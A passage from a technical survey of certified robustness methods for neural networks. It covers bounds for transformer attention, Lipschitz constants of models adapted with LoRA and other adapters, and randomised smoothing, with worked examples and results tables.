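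Liu and colleagues take a different route to the same mixes. The tightest lower bound that the two planes offer is the larger of them at each point, which equals

P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁)

where P₁ and P₂ are the planes. Replacing this ReLU by its lower line αx gives (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂. The benefit of the detour is that methods for choosing ReLU slopes now also work for attention. Their tool, BuFFeT, has one version that applies the area rule and another that optimises the slopes in the manner of α-CROWN.

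| Method | Largest model tested | Certified radius compared with fixed planes | Computing time compared with fixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed planes (Huang, Wei and colleagues) | 3 layers, width 256 | 0.3% to 10% larger on average | up to 100 seconds instead of 21 for one radius |
| BuFFeT with the area rule | 6 layers, width 512 | up to 1.8 times on single inputs | 1.1 to 1.7 times |
| BuFFeT with optimised slopes | 6 layers, width 512 | up to 3.6 times on single inputs | 33 to 97 times |

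The radii in the table are not directly comparable, because Huang, Wei and colleagues give averages over inputs and Liu and colleagues give the largest improvement. BuFFeT was about as good as the fixed planes on one-layer models, and its advantage appeared as the number of layers increased. On TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 2.7 times as large. On the six-layer film-review model, it needed an average of 16 minutes per input to find the largest certifiable radius, while the fixed planes needed 11 seconds.

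These are still easy conditions for a language model. In both groups' main experiments, the attacker changes the vector of a single word. The standard models in Liu and colleagues' tests also use a simplified normalisation layer that does not divide by the standard deviation, which removes one more nonlinear step from the proof.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

Softmax is the other obstacle in an attention head. Verifiers usually bound each attention weight first and then combine the weights with the values, so the bounds allow weights that do not sum to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds the weighted average directly. Given an interval for every score and a fixed coefficient c_j for every key, it finds the exact minimum of the softmax-weighted average of the c_j.

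Raising a key's score gives it more weight, which lowers the weighted average only if the key's coefficient is below the current average. The average is therefore smallest when keys with coefficients below some threshold have their highest permitted scores and the rest have their lowest. Once the coefficients are sorted, only the position of the switch from high to low scores is unknown, so K keys require checking K + 1 positions instead of 2ᴷ combinations of endpoints.

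For three keys with scores between 0 and 1 and coefficients 0, 1 and 3, the four candidates are 1.33, 0.85, 0.89 and 1.33. The exact minimum is therefore 0.85, which occurs when the first key has a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0. Bounding each weight separately lets it fall to 0.155, which gives a lower bound of 0.155 × 1 + 0.155 × 3 = 0.62. This is below the exact minimum because the second and third keys cannot both have their smallest weight at once.

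The gains are large where wide score intervals make CROWN's softmax bound loose. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained small image classifiers with one attention block to tell handwritten zeros from ones. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the exact step raised this to 77.8%. The improvement was smaller in a complete block, with a residual connection and a feed-forward part after the attention. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the exact step raised certified accuracy at radius 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. The model classified 70.8% of unaltered images correctly.

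They also prove that no sound method can do better if it knows only the coefficients and the score intervals. Any further improvement has to use information that the intervals discard, namely that changing one token moves several scores together and moves a key's value along with its score.

### Why a moving query makes the problem hard

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) asks how precisely any method can bound a single attention head. The head's weights are fixed, each token's vector varies within a given set, and the quantity to bound is a linear function of the head's output, such as its contribution to the difference between two class scores. Softmax is easy to handle once the intervals for the attention scores are known, so the difficulty is in bounding the product of a query and a key when both vary.

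Consider a query u and a key v with two coordinates each, all between −1 and 1, and the score

u₁v₁ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ − u₂v₂

If the query is fixed at (1, 1), the score is 2v₁, and its maximum is 2. If the query also varies, each of the four terms can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives 4. But the first two terms can both reach 1 only if v₁ and v₂ have the same sign, and the last two only if they have opposite signs, so the true maximum is still 2. With hundreds of coordinates, the signs can conflict in a vast number of ways.

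Ataei shows that resolving these conflicts is as hard as the maximum-cut problem, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The proof encodes a graph in the matrix that links query and key, and arranges the head so that its output rises with the score. Finding the head's worst case would then also find the largest cut. Certifying a head exactly is therefore NP-hard when the query and a key vary within boxes, even with two tokens.

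Approximating the output bounds is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can come within 0.5% of the output's range for every two-token head whose score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. That is a modest variation, since raising a score by 1 multiplies the key's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. The theorem applies to CROWN and any other polynomial-time verifier, but it is a worst-case result, so a particular trained head can be much easier. For balls, the complexity is still open when there are more keys or the values also vary.

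With a fixed query the problem comes apart. Each score then depends on one token only, and the head's output is the ratio

Σ e^{s_j} h_j / Σ e^{s_j}

where h_j is the value of key j in the direction of interest. The output can reach a level λ only if the sum of e^{s_j}(h_j − λ) can reach zero, and this sum can be maximised one key at a time. A search over λ then finds the exact worst case.

Suppose one key has a fixed score of 0 and value of 0, and the other has score x and value 2 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. For λ = 1, the fixed key contributes −1 and the moving key contributes e^x(1 − x), which has a maximum of 1 at x = 0. The maximum sum is therefore zero, so the worst-case output is 1. Bounding weight and value separately combines the largest weight, 0.73, with the largest value, 3, and gives 2.19. No input can reach this bound, because the moving key's value falls as its weight rises.

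The same method gives exact answers when every token, including the query, has a list of permitted substitutes, because a verifier can try the query's candidates one by one. For 20 tokens with six candidates each, the verifier computes several hundred scores instead of checking 3.7 quadrillion texts. This works only when each vector depends on its own token alone, which is true in a model's first attention layer but not after attention has mixed the tokens.

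### Bounding a whole head at once

For a moving query, Ataei computes a bound by conic programming, a form of convex optimisation. The program has a variable for every product of two unknowns, such as a query coordinate times a key coordinate. These variables form a matrix, which must be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of true products always is. Requiring the matrix to have rank one as well would make the program exact but no longer convex, so the program omits that requirement.

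To handle softmax, the program uses the logarithm t_j of each attention weight a_j. The condition a_j ≥ e^{t_j} is convex, so the program includes it unchanged. It relaxes the opposite condition, a_j ≤ e^{t_j}, which is not convex, by replacing the exponential curve with the straight line between its endpoints. On an interval of width w, the line lies above the curve by at most w²/8 times the curve's highest value there. The error is therefore at most 0.5% of that value when w is 0.2 and 0.125% when w is 0.1.

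Ataei bounds the total gap between certificate and worst case by a sum of three errors:

- the softmax error, which counts only for keys whose value can exceed the head's output
- the error from the query–key products, which vanishes when the query is fixed
- the error from treating a key's weight and its value as partly independent

All of these gaps shrink with the square of the perturbation radius, which is called second-order accuracy. The output itself changes in proportion to the radius, so halving the radius quarters the gap and halves it relative to the true change in output. When a method bounds weights and values separately, its gap can remain a constant fraction of that change however small the perturbation is.

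CROWN bounds one operation at a time, which Ataei's analysis shows can loosen the overall bound. The sum x² + y² over a disc of radius 1 has a maximum of 1. A linear upper bound on x² alone must allow for the value 1, and so must one on y² alone, so the two bounds add up to 2. In d dimensions the separate bounds add up to d, while the true maximum stays at 1. Ataei proves that any verifier of this kind adds up separate bounds in this way for the curved part of a function, which is what remains after subtracting its linear approximation. For the variance inside GPT-2 small's normalisation layers, the sum is 767 times the true value. For a single layer of operations, no choice of slopes removes this excess, including the slopes α-CROWN chooses.

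When Ataei ran CROWN on the curved parts of GPT-2 blocks, the looseness of its bounds closely followed the predicted factor, which had a median of 140. The factor does not apply to a block's whole output, because the output also has a linear part, which CROWN can handle well at small radii.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei compared the methods on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, using five short prompts. Each token's vector could vary within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The table gives the median amount by which each certificate exceeded the worst case, as a percentage of the range over which the output can move. For the moving query, the worst case is the worst output that a search found, so the true gaps may be smaller.

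| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| moving | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| moving | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| moving | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head and in all 5,760 comparisons. Its gap was typically 4 to 20 times smaller. IBP was useless here because its median gaps were at least 5.7 times the output's range. At a radius of 0.2% with a fixed query, CROWN's gap was already within 2% of the output's range, so a tighter certificate changes little. A tighter certificate matters most when the query moves and the radius approaches 1%. CROWN's gap shrank roughly with the square of the radius, though no theorem guarantees this.

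Running α-CROWN for longer did not help. On one prompt, going from 20 to 500 iterations changed the median ratio of its gap to the conic gap by less than 0.1%. But the conic certificate is far slower. With a moving query that reads five positions, it took a median of 22 seconds per head, while CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. With 13 positions, the conic certificate's time rose to more than six minutes.

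Each certificate covers a single head and starts from the normalised vectors that the head takes as input. The certificates do not cover GPT-2's answer to a changed prompt, because that would also require bounds for the layers before and after each head. Ataei names certifying across layers as the next step. The permitted changes are also small, because GPT-2's attention scores are highly sensitive to them. For changes larger than about 0.4% of a vector's length, second-order accuracy has little effect for the typical head.

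### Where the adapter enters the formulas

A head depends on its weights through two matrices. M determines where it attends, through the score z_iᵀMz_j, and N determines what it writes, as the average of the vectors Nz_j. With LoRA updates to the query, key and value matrices they become

M = (W_Q + sB_Q A_Q)ᵀ(W_K + sB_K A_K) / √d_k

N = W_O(W_V + sB_V A_V)

Ataei's theorems hold for any M and N, so they cover an adapted head without modification. The amount of computation does not grow either, because each head of GPT-2 small depends on a token through at most 192 directions (64 each for query, key and value), and a LoRA update changes the directions but not this limit.

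A value update does not change M, so for a given set of incoming vectors, a verifier can reuse the score intervals and attention weights computed for the frozen head and only has to bound the new values. A query or key update changes the scores, and the effect can be large even when the update's rank is low. In the previous section's LoRA example, the update changed W₀ from the identity to [2 1; −1 0]. If these are the query matrices before and after adaptation, the key matrix stays the identity, and the query token is fixed at (1, 0), then the frozen head's score is z₁/√2 and the adapted head's score is (2z₁ − z₂)/√2, where z₁ and z₂ are the key token's coordinates. If each coordinate can move by ε, the update triples the width of the score interval. The softmax error grows with the square of that width, so for small ε it becomes roughly nine times as large.

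A bottleneck adapter sits outside the attention head and needs its own pair of bounding lines for each hidden unit. A tuned prompt supplies extra keys and values to the head. In GPT-2 and similar models, tokens can't attend to later positions, so if the prompt is at the front, changes to the text after it leave the prompt's vectors fixed in every layer. The prompt's attention scores still vary with the query, but only linearly, so they avoid the product of a varying query and a varying key that makes certification hard.

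Ataei measured only the original GPT-2 weights, so the effect of a trained adapter on these gaps remains unknown. The theory suggests controlling this effect through the constant in front of the squared radius, which has an explicit formula and grows with the size of M. Ataei proposes using this constant as a penalty during training. With LoRA, the penalty could change only B and A. Because M contains the sum of the frozen weights and the update, training could still make M smaller than it was in the frozen head by cancelling the directions that the frozen matrices stretch most. But an update of rank r can cancel at most r such directions in each matrix, so a head that is sensitive in many directions would stay sensitive.

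## Lipschitz bounds on adapted models

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A verifier has to recompute interval and linear bounds for every input, but it can compute a Lipschitz bound once for the whole model, and certifying an input then takes about as long as classifying it. For a given margin between the predicted class's score and the other classes' scores, a smaller constant means a larger certified radius. In an adapted model, most of the constant usually comes from the frozen weights.

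### From a constant to a radius

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. Suppose the vector of logits has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L. If an attacker moves the input a distance d, the vector then moves at most Ld. To change the answer, the attacker must close the gap between the highest logit and a rival. A movement of length Ld closes the most when it lowers one logit by Ld/√2 and raises the other by the same amount, which closes a gap of √2·Ld. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

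R = (logit gap) / (√2 L)

where the gap is the difference between the two highest logits. With a gap of 3 and L = 2, the radius is 3/2.83 ≈ 1.06.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the radius for two classes and a single score f as |f(x)|/L. For a linear classifier, L is the norm of its weights, so this is the exact formula from the first section. For a deep network, L is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the radius shrinks as the bound gets looser.

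### How the constants multiply

If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all layers therefore gives a sound upper bound on the network's constant. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. A block with a residual connection has a constant of at most 1 plus that of its branch.

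A branch with a constant of 0.5 thus gives a block with a bound of 1.5. Over 24 such blocks the bound becomes 1.5²⁴ ≈ 16,800, and a logit gap of 10 gives a certified radius of only 0.0004. With a bound of 1.1 per block, the total bound would be 9.8 and the radius 0.72.

The product can be far above the true constant because it assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) each have norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Gupta and Verma (2023) note in *CertViT* that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard.

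A bottleneck adapter with ReLU has a bound of 1 + ‖W_up‖‖W_down‖. For the small adapter h = x − ReLU(x), this gives 2, although the true constant is 1. As with IBP, inserting such an adapter can never lower the bound. One special form at least avoids raising it. Among the layers that Hu and colleagues list from earlier work is

x − 2AᵀReLU(Ax) / ‖A‖²

This is a bottleneck adapter whose up-projection is a fixed multiple of the transpose of its down-projection A. Its Jacobian is I − 2AᵀDA/‖A‖², where D is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. This matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1, so the adapter's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any A that training produces.

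### What a LoRA update can and cannot change

With the scaling constant set to 1, a LoRA layer multiplies its input x by W₀ + BA. The result is at most as long as W₀x and BAx together. A stretches x by at most ‖A‖, and B stretches the result by at most ‖B‖, so

‖W₀ + BA‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + ‖B‖‖A‖

In the earlier example, W₀ is the identity, B is the column (1, −1) and A is the row (1, 1). B and A each have norm √2, so the bound is 1 + √2·√2 = 3. The merged matrix [2 1; −1 0] has norm 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. This 24% overestimate is tolerable in one layer, but repeated over 24 layers it makes the product of the layer bounds about 180 times too large. As with intervals, merging first and then bounding the norm of the merged matrix gives a tighter bound.

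The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit:

‖W₀ + BA‖ ≥ ‖W₀‖ − ‖BA‖

Adding a small update to a layer with a large norm therefore leaves the norm large. If 24 frozen layers each have norm 1.5 and each update has norm at most 0.05, the product of the adapted layers' norms, which bounds the Lipschitz constant, ranges from 1.45²⁴ ≈ 7,500 for the most favourable updates to 1.55²⁴ ≈ 37,000 for the least favourable.

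A larger update can lower the norm further, but its rank limits how far. A rank-r update always maps some nonzero combination of the r + 1 directions that W₀ stretches most to zero, and in that direction the adapted layer behaves exactly like the frozen one. A rank-8 update therefore cannot bring the norm below the ninth-largest singular value of W₀ (the singular values are the stretch factors in its principal directions). Layers without an adapter keep their original Lipschitz constants.

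### Attention has no global constant

The product rule requires a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no such constant in any ℓp norm when its inputs are unbounded.

An example with three tokens shows why. Their vectors are the single numbers q, c and −c, and the head's query, key and value matrices all equal 1. At q = 0, the first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is 0. If q rises slightly, the weight on c grows and the weight on −c shrinks. The output then changes (1 + 2c²)/3 times as fast as q. This ratio is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It grows because a larger c makes the attention weights shift faster and also makes the values they multiply larger in magnitude.

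*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) does not consider this a significant limitation in practice, because the real input space is finite and therefore bounded. Bounded inputs give a finite constant, but it can still be too large to certify anything. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for attention grows with input size and sequence length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that for token vectors within a fixed radius, the constant grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, so going from 16 tokens to 1,024 can multiply the bound by eight. For some configurations, like the three tokens above, the constant grows with the square of the radius.

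### Lowering the constant of a pre-trained transformer

With CertViT, Gupta and Verma tried to certify vision transformers that had already been trained in the ordinary way. They first replaced dot-product attention with a version that scores a query and a key by the distance between them, which has a finite Lipschitz constant if the two share their weights, and trained it while the other encoder layers stayed frozen. For each layer, they then alternated between moving every weight towards zero and restoring the layer's original outputs on training data. A final round of training recovered some of the lost accuracy. CertViT is not an adapter method, because it changes the pre-trained weights, but it also starts from a pre-trained model.

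A transformer with 1.1 million parameters for classifying handwritten digits initially had a Lipschitz bound of 1.4 × 10¹³. CertViT reduced the bound to 1.2 and certified 54.5% of the digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, while accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.8%.

On ImageNet photographs, the method certified images for only two of 14 pre-trained models, both among the smallest. The table compares some of them with LipNeXt, a network that Hu and colleagues designed for certification and trained from scratch. The ℓ2 radius is 36/255 ≈ 0.14 throughout:

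| Model | Parameters | Bound on the constant | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny with CertViT | 5.2 million | 10.9 | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| DeiT-Tiny with CertViT | 5.2 million | 13.6 | 67.2% | 17.3% |
| ViT-Small with CertViT | 20.2 million | 72.9 | 69.2% | 0% |
| ViT-Large with CertViT | 278 million | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 77.8% | 0% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
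| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The zeros follow from the radius formula, which at this radius requires a logit gap of about 2.2 for a constant of 10.9 and 14.6 for a constant of 72.9. Gupta and Verma blame their very loose bound, which grows with depth and the number of parameters. The large model still classified 74.8% of a sample of 1,000 images correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy could be between 0% and about 75%.

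Their constants are also slightly too small. They use 1.12 for GELU, whose steepest slope is about 1.129. If that factor appears once in each of 12 layers, the product is up to 10% too low, and certificates for images close to the limit may not hold.

### Building a network with constant 1

LipNeXt avoids the multiplication problem because every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing distances. The product of their norms is therefore 1, and this bound is exact for a chain of orthogonal layers.

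An ordinary training step would leave the matrices no longer orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by another that is nearly a rotation, which they compute from the gradient using a few terms of a series. The small errors from this approximation add up, so once per epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The network mixes information between positions in an image without attention, by shifting a quarter of the channels by one position, in four directions. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. For the nonlinear step, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which never increases a distance.

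The two-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 36/255. A second model of the same size, trained for larger changes, certified 22.4% at radius 1 and classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. The best earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison at radius 1 certified 14.2%, but it had only 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt led the best earlier model by just half a percentage point, although only the earlier model had extra training images from a generator.

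Both radii are small for a photograph. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels, an ℓ2 change of 36/255 could alter one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or every value by less than a tenth of a step. At radius 1, a change spread evenly would alter each value by about two thirds of a step.

Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose with network size on 400 ImageNet classes. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 did not help further. On CIFAR-10, a larger network had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the largest radius they tested, until they added generated training images.

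These results concern image classifiers in which every weight was specially trained. A LoRA update would break such a network's orthogonality, but here a small adapter norm would limit the increase in the Lipschitz bound. Updating one matrix in each of 32 blocks raises the bound from 1 to at most 1.05³² ≈ 4.8 if each update has norm 0.05, and to at most 1.4 if each has norm 0.01. A bottleneck adapter of the special form above would keep the bound at 1.

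### Counting edits instead of distances

For text, a Lipschitz bound can measure changes to the input by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) takes this approach. Its method, LipsLev, computes an upper bound G on how much one edit can change the gap between two class scores. Dividing the gap by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the predicted class.

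LipsLev computes G for convolutional classifiers as the product of three factors. The first is the largest change that one edit can make to the sequence of character vectors. An insertion or deletion counts as the length of the vector, and a replacement as the distance between the two vectors. The second factor is the sum of the norms of the filter's slices, because each slice passes over every character once. The third is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. If the factors are 2, 1 and 0.5, then G = 1, and a gap of 2.6 certifies two edits.

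Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. The table gives their results with ℓ2 norms inside the network:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Exhaustive check, one edit | IBP, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 70.0% | 48.8% | 16.1% | 14.6% | 0.7% |
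| Fake-News | 98.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 71.3% |
| IMDB | 60.6% | 46.7% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 0.9% |

LipsLev beat IBP only on AG News, and the exhaustive check shows that LipsLev's bound is often loose. It was much faster, though, taking about 0.01 seconds per text on AG News, while IBP and the exhaustive check each took about 30 seconds because a single edit can produce up to 85,686 versions of a text. Neither slower method could handle two edits. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts.

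The networks had a single convolutional layer, and limiting their Lipschitz constant lowered accuracy. On SST-2, ordinary training reached about 87% accuracy, but G was 129 and the model produced no certificates. Dividing by the constants lowered accuracy to about 67% on the same validation set. Adding G to the training loss as a penalty worked no better. A moderate penalty gave 81.6% accuracy but only 0.1% certified accuracy. A stronger penalty raised certified accuracy to 34.1%, but the model was little better than one that always gives the same answer.

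In modern language models, one typing error can change several tokens, and nobody has a Lipschitz constant for tokenization. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also list self-attention and scale as open problems.

### Do Lipschitz limits cost too much?

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that global Lipschitz limits do not suit language models because the limits measure distances between embeddings rather than texts, their pessimism compounds across layers, and attention loses the sharp contrasts it needs to pick out particular tokens. They conclude that training with these limits sacrifices accuracy for certificates too weak to justify the loss. They base this argument on earlier work and do not test it experimentally.

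LipNeXt addresses the point about layers well, since its bound does not grow with depth. LipsLev partly addresses the point about distance, but only for one-layer networks. Neither model uses attention, so neither addresses that point. The loss of accuracy also remains large. ViT-Large classified 82.6% of ImageNet images correctly before any changes, compared with 57.0% for the LipNeXt model trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the one trained for the larger radius. The objection is therefore too strong for networks in general, but the evidence so far supports it for transformers. Averaging a model's output over random noise also gives a Lipschitz function, without restricting the layers.

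### Adapter penalties and guarantees for random changes

Some work on language models uses norms or Lipschitz constants without certifying robustness against an attacker. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to LoRA training equal to the sum of ‖B‖‖A‖ over all adapted query and key matrices. They use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the penalty limits how far each update can stretch a change in its input.

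But a change δ in a layer's input changes the query through both W₀ and BA, and the penalty affects only the change through BA. If W₀ has norm 10, shrinking the update's norm from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the layer's bound only from 10.5 to 10.1. Li and colleagues say that they make no certification claim.

Their measurements also show that a smaller adapter is not necessarily more robust. They trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to summarise biomedical articles, then tested it on articles with typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases. Their method and an earlier one, SMART, had the same combined error score of 0.442, although adapter size, by their measure, was 58 with their method and 462 with SMART. Their method also includes a loss that compares the meaning of summary segments, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm penalty.

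Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, do give certificates, but for random changes. They assume that each of n input coordinates changes independently by at most c. For m inputs, with probability at least 1 − φ, a model output then moves by less than

C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

where γ is the output's Lipschitz constant and C is the largest average shift that the noise causes. If C is large, a small γ cannot make the bound small. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract a correction from the output to reduce C.

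If an output sums 4,096 coordinates, each with weight 0.01, and each coordinate can change by at most 0.01, an attacker who shifts them all in the same direction can move the output by 0.41. If the changes are random and average zero, C is zero. With γ set to 0.01, the weight of a single coordinate, the formula then gives 0.027 for 200 inputs at 95% confidence. If γ is an ℓ2 constant instead, the formula always gives more than the ordinary worst-case bound, cγ√n.

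A second version of the bound replaces the Lipschitz constant with the variance of the output's change, so it also applies to attention. It is much looser, allowing a shift of C plus 63 standard deviations in the same setting.

Zhou and colleagues tested their corrections on three language models with seven to eight billion parameters, far larger than any transformer with a useful Lipschitz certificate against an attacker. The random changes included typos, invisible characters and different prompt formats. The paper also cites a study of 52 tasks in which ordinary LoRA training did not consistently make models more robust to such changes, even with varied prompts in the training data. An attacker, however, can search for the rare typo that the probability φ leaves out.

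## Randomised smoothing with adapters trained on noise

Randomised smoothing certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, so it doesn't need layer-by-layer bounds. The certified radius grows as more of the votes agree, and training an adapter on noise can increase that agreement.

### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem on which most later work relies. Let f be any classifier. The noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output for a noisy copy of x. If that class has a probability p above one half, g gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

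R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the votes. Suppose an attacker changes x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in that direction. We know only that f assigns a share p of the original cloud to class A. The worst f places its wrong answers where they gain most from the move, which is as far as possible in the direction of δ. Its decision boundary is then flat and at right angles to δ, and the share of class A in the moved cloud is

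Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 61% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 can reduce its share to 50%.

The proof depends on f only through p, which describes f's final answers, so the theorem applies to a transformer with billions of weights as well as to a linear classifier. The theorem is also tight, meaning that if p is all we know about f, we can't prove a larger radius, because f could be the worst classifier from the proof. The true radius for a particular network may be larger.

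For a linear classifier, the result is exact. The first section's example had a score of 8 and a weight norm of 5, so its radius was 1.6. Noise with σ = 1 shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation 5. The score stays positive with probability Φ(8/5), or 94.5%, so the formula again gives a radius of 1.6.

Cohen and colleagues also point to a later result that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With σ = 0.5 this bound is 2, however steep the network is. The formula for R therefore divides a score, Φ⁻¹(p), by the bound on its Lipschitz constant.

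With more than two classes, a sharper version of the theorem also uses the probability q of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the sharper formula gives 0.77σ, while the simpler one gives 0.25σ. Researchers usually replace q with 1 − p, which turns the sharper formula into the simpler one and leaves only one probability to estimate.

### Why sampling limits the radius

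Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall into that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius that the limit gives. Otherwise abstain.

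The second step needs new copies because the winning class may lead partly by chance, and counting the same copies again would then overstate p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies fall into the guessed class. The lower limit on p is then 0.897, which gives a radius of 0.63, close to the 0.64 for p = 0.9. With 900 of 1,000 copies, the lower limit is 0.867 and the radius falls to 0.56.

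The certificate is therefore probabilistic. For each image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the random noise led to a radius that is too large. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows up to ten wrong certificates on average. The φ in Zhou and colleagues' random-change guarantee is a different kind of probability, because that guarantee leaves out rare changes to the input. If the lower limit on p is correct, a smoothing certificate covers every change within the radius.

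The certificate also applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, while a deployed system can only sample finitely many. On ImageNet, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Their prediction procedure abstains when the votes for the top two classes are too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker inside the certified radius cannot change the winner of the ideal vote but can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often abstains.

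Sampling also sets a ceiling on the radius. If all n copies fall into the same class, the 99.9% lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/n), because any smaller p would produce n agreeing copies less than 0.1% of the time. The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)):

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
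| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 4.35 |

Going from 100,000 to a million noisy copies takes ten times the computation and raises the largest certifiable radius by only 14%. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, which Cohen and colleagues round to 10⁵, and certifying 5σ takes about 24 million.

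The largest radius that can be certified grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise also makes images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it was only 44% accurate, but with the larger noise they could certify 12% of images at radius 3.

### What the adapter changes

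The noise is far larger than the changes that the certificate covers. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the certified radii are rarely above 3. A model trained only on clean photographs often misclassifies these noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained their whole network on noisy images.

To raise p, the developer adds fresh noise to each training image and trains only the adapter to predict the original label. At σ = 0.5, a model that classifies 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly has a radius of 0.13 for that image. The radius is 0.82 at 95% and 1.16 at 99%. If no class reaches 50%, the standard procedure does not certify a radius for that image.

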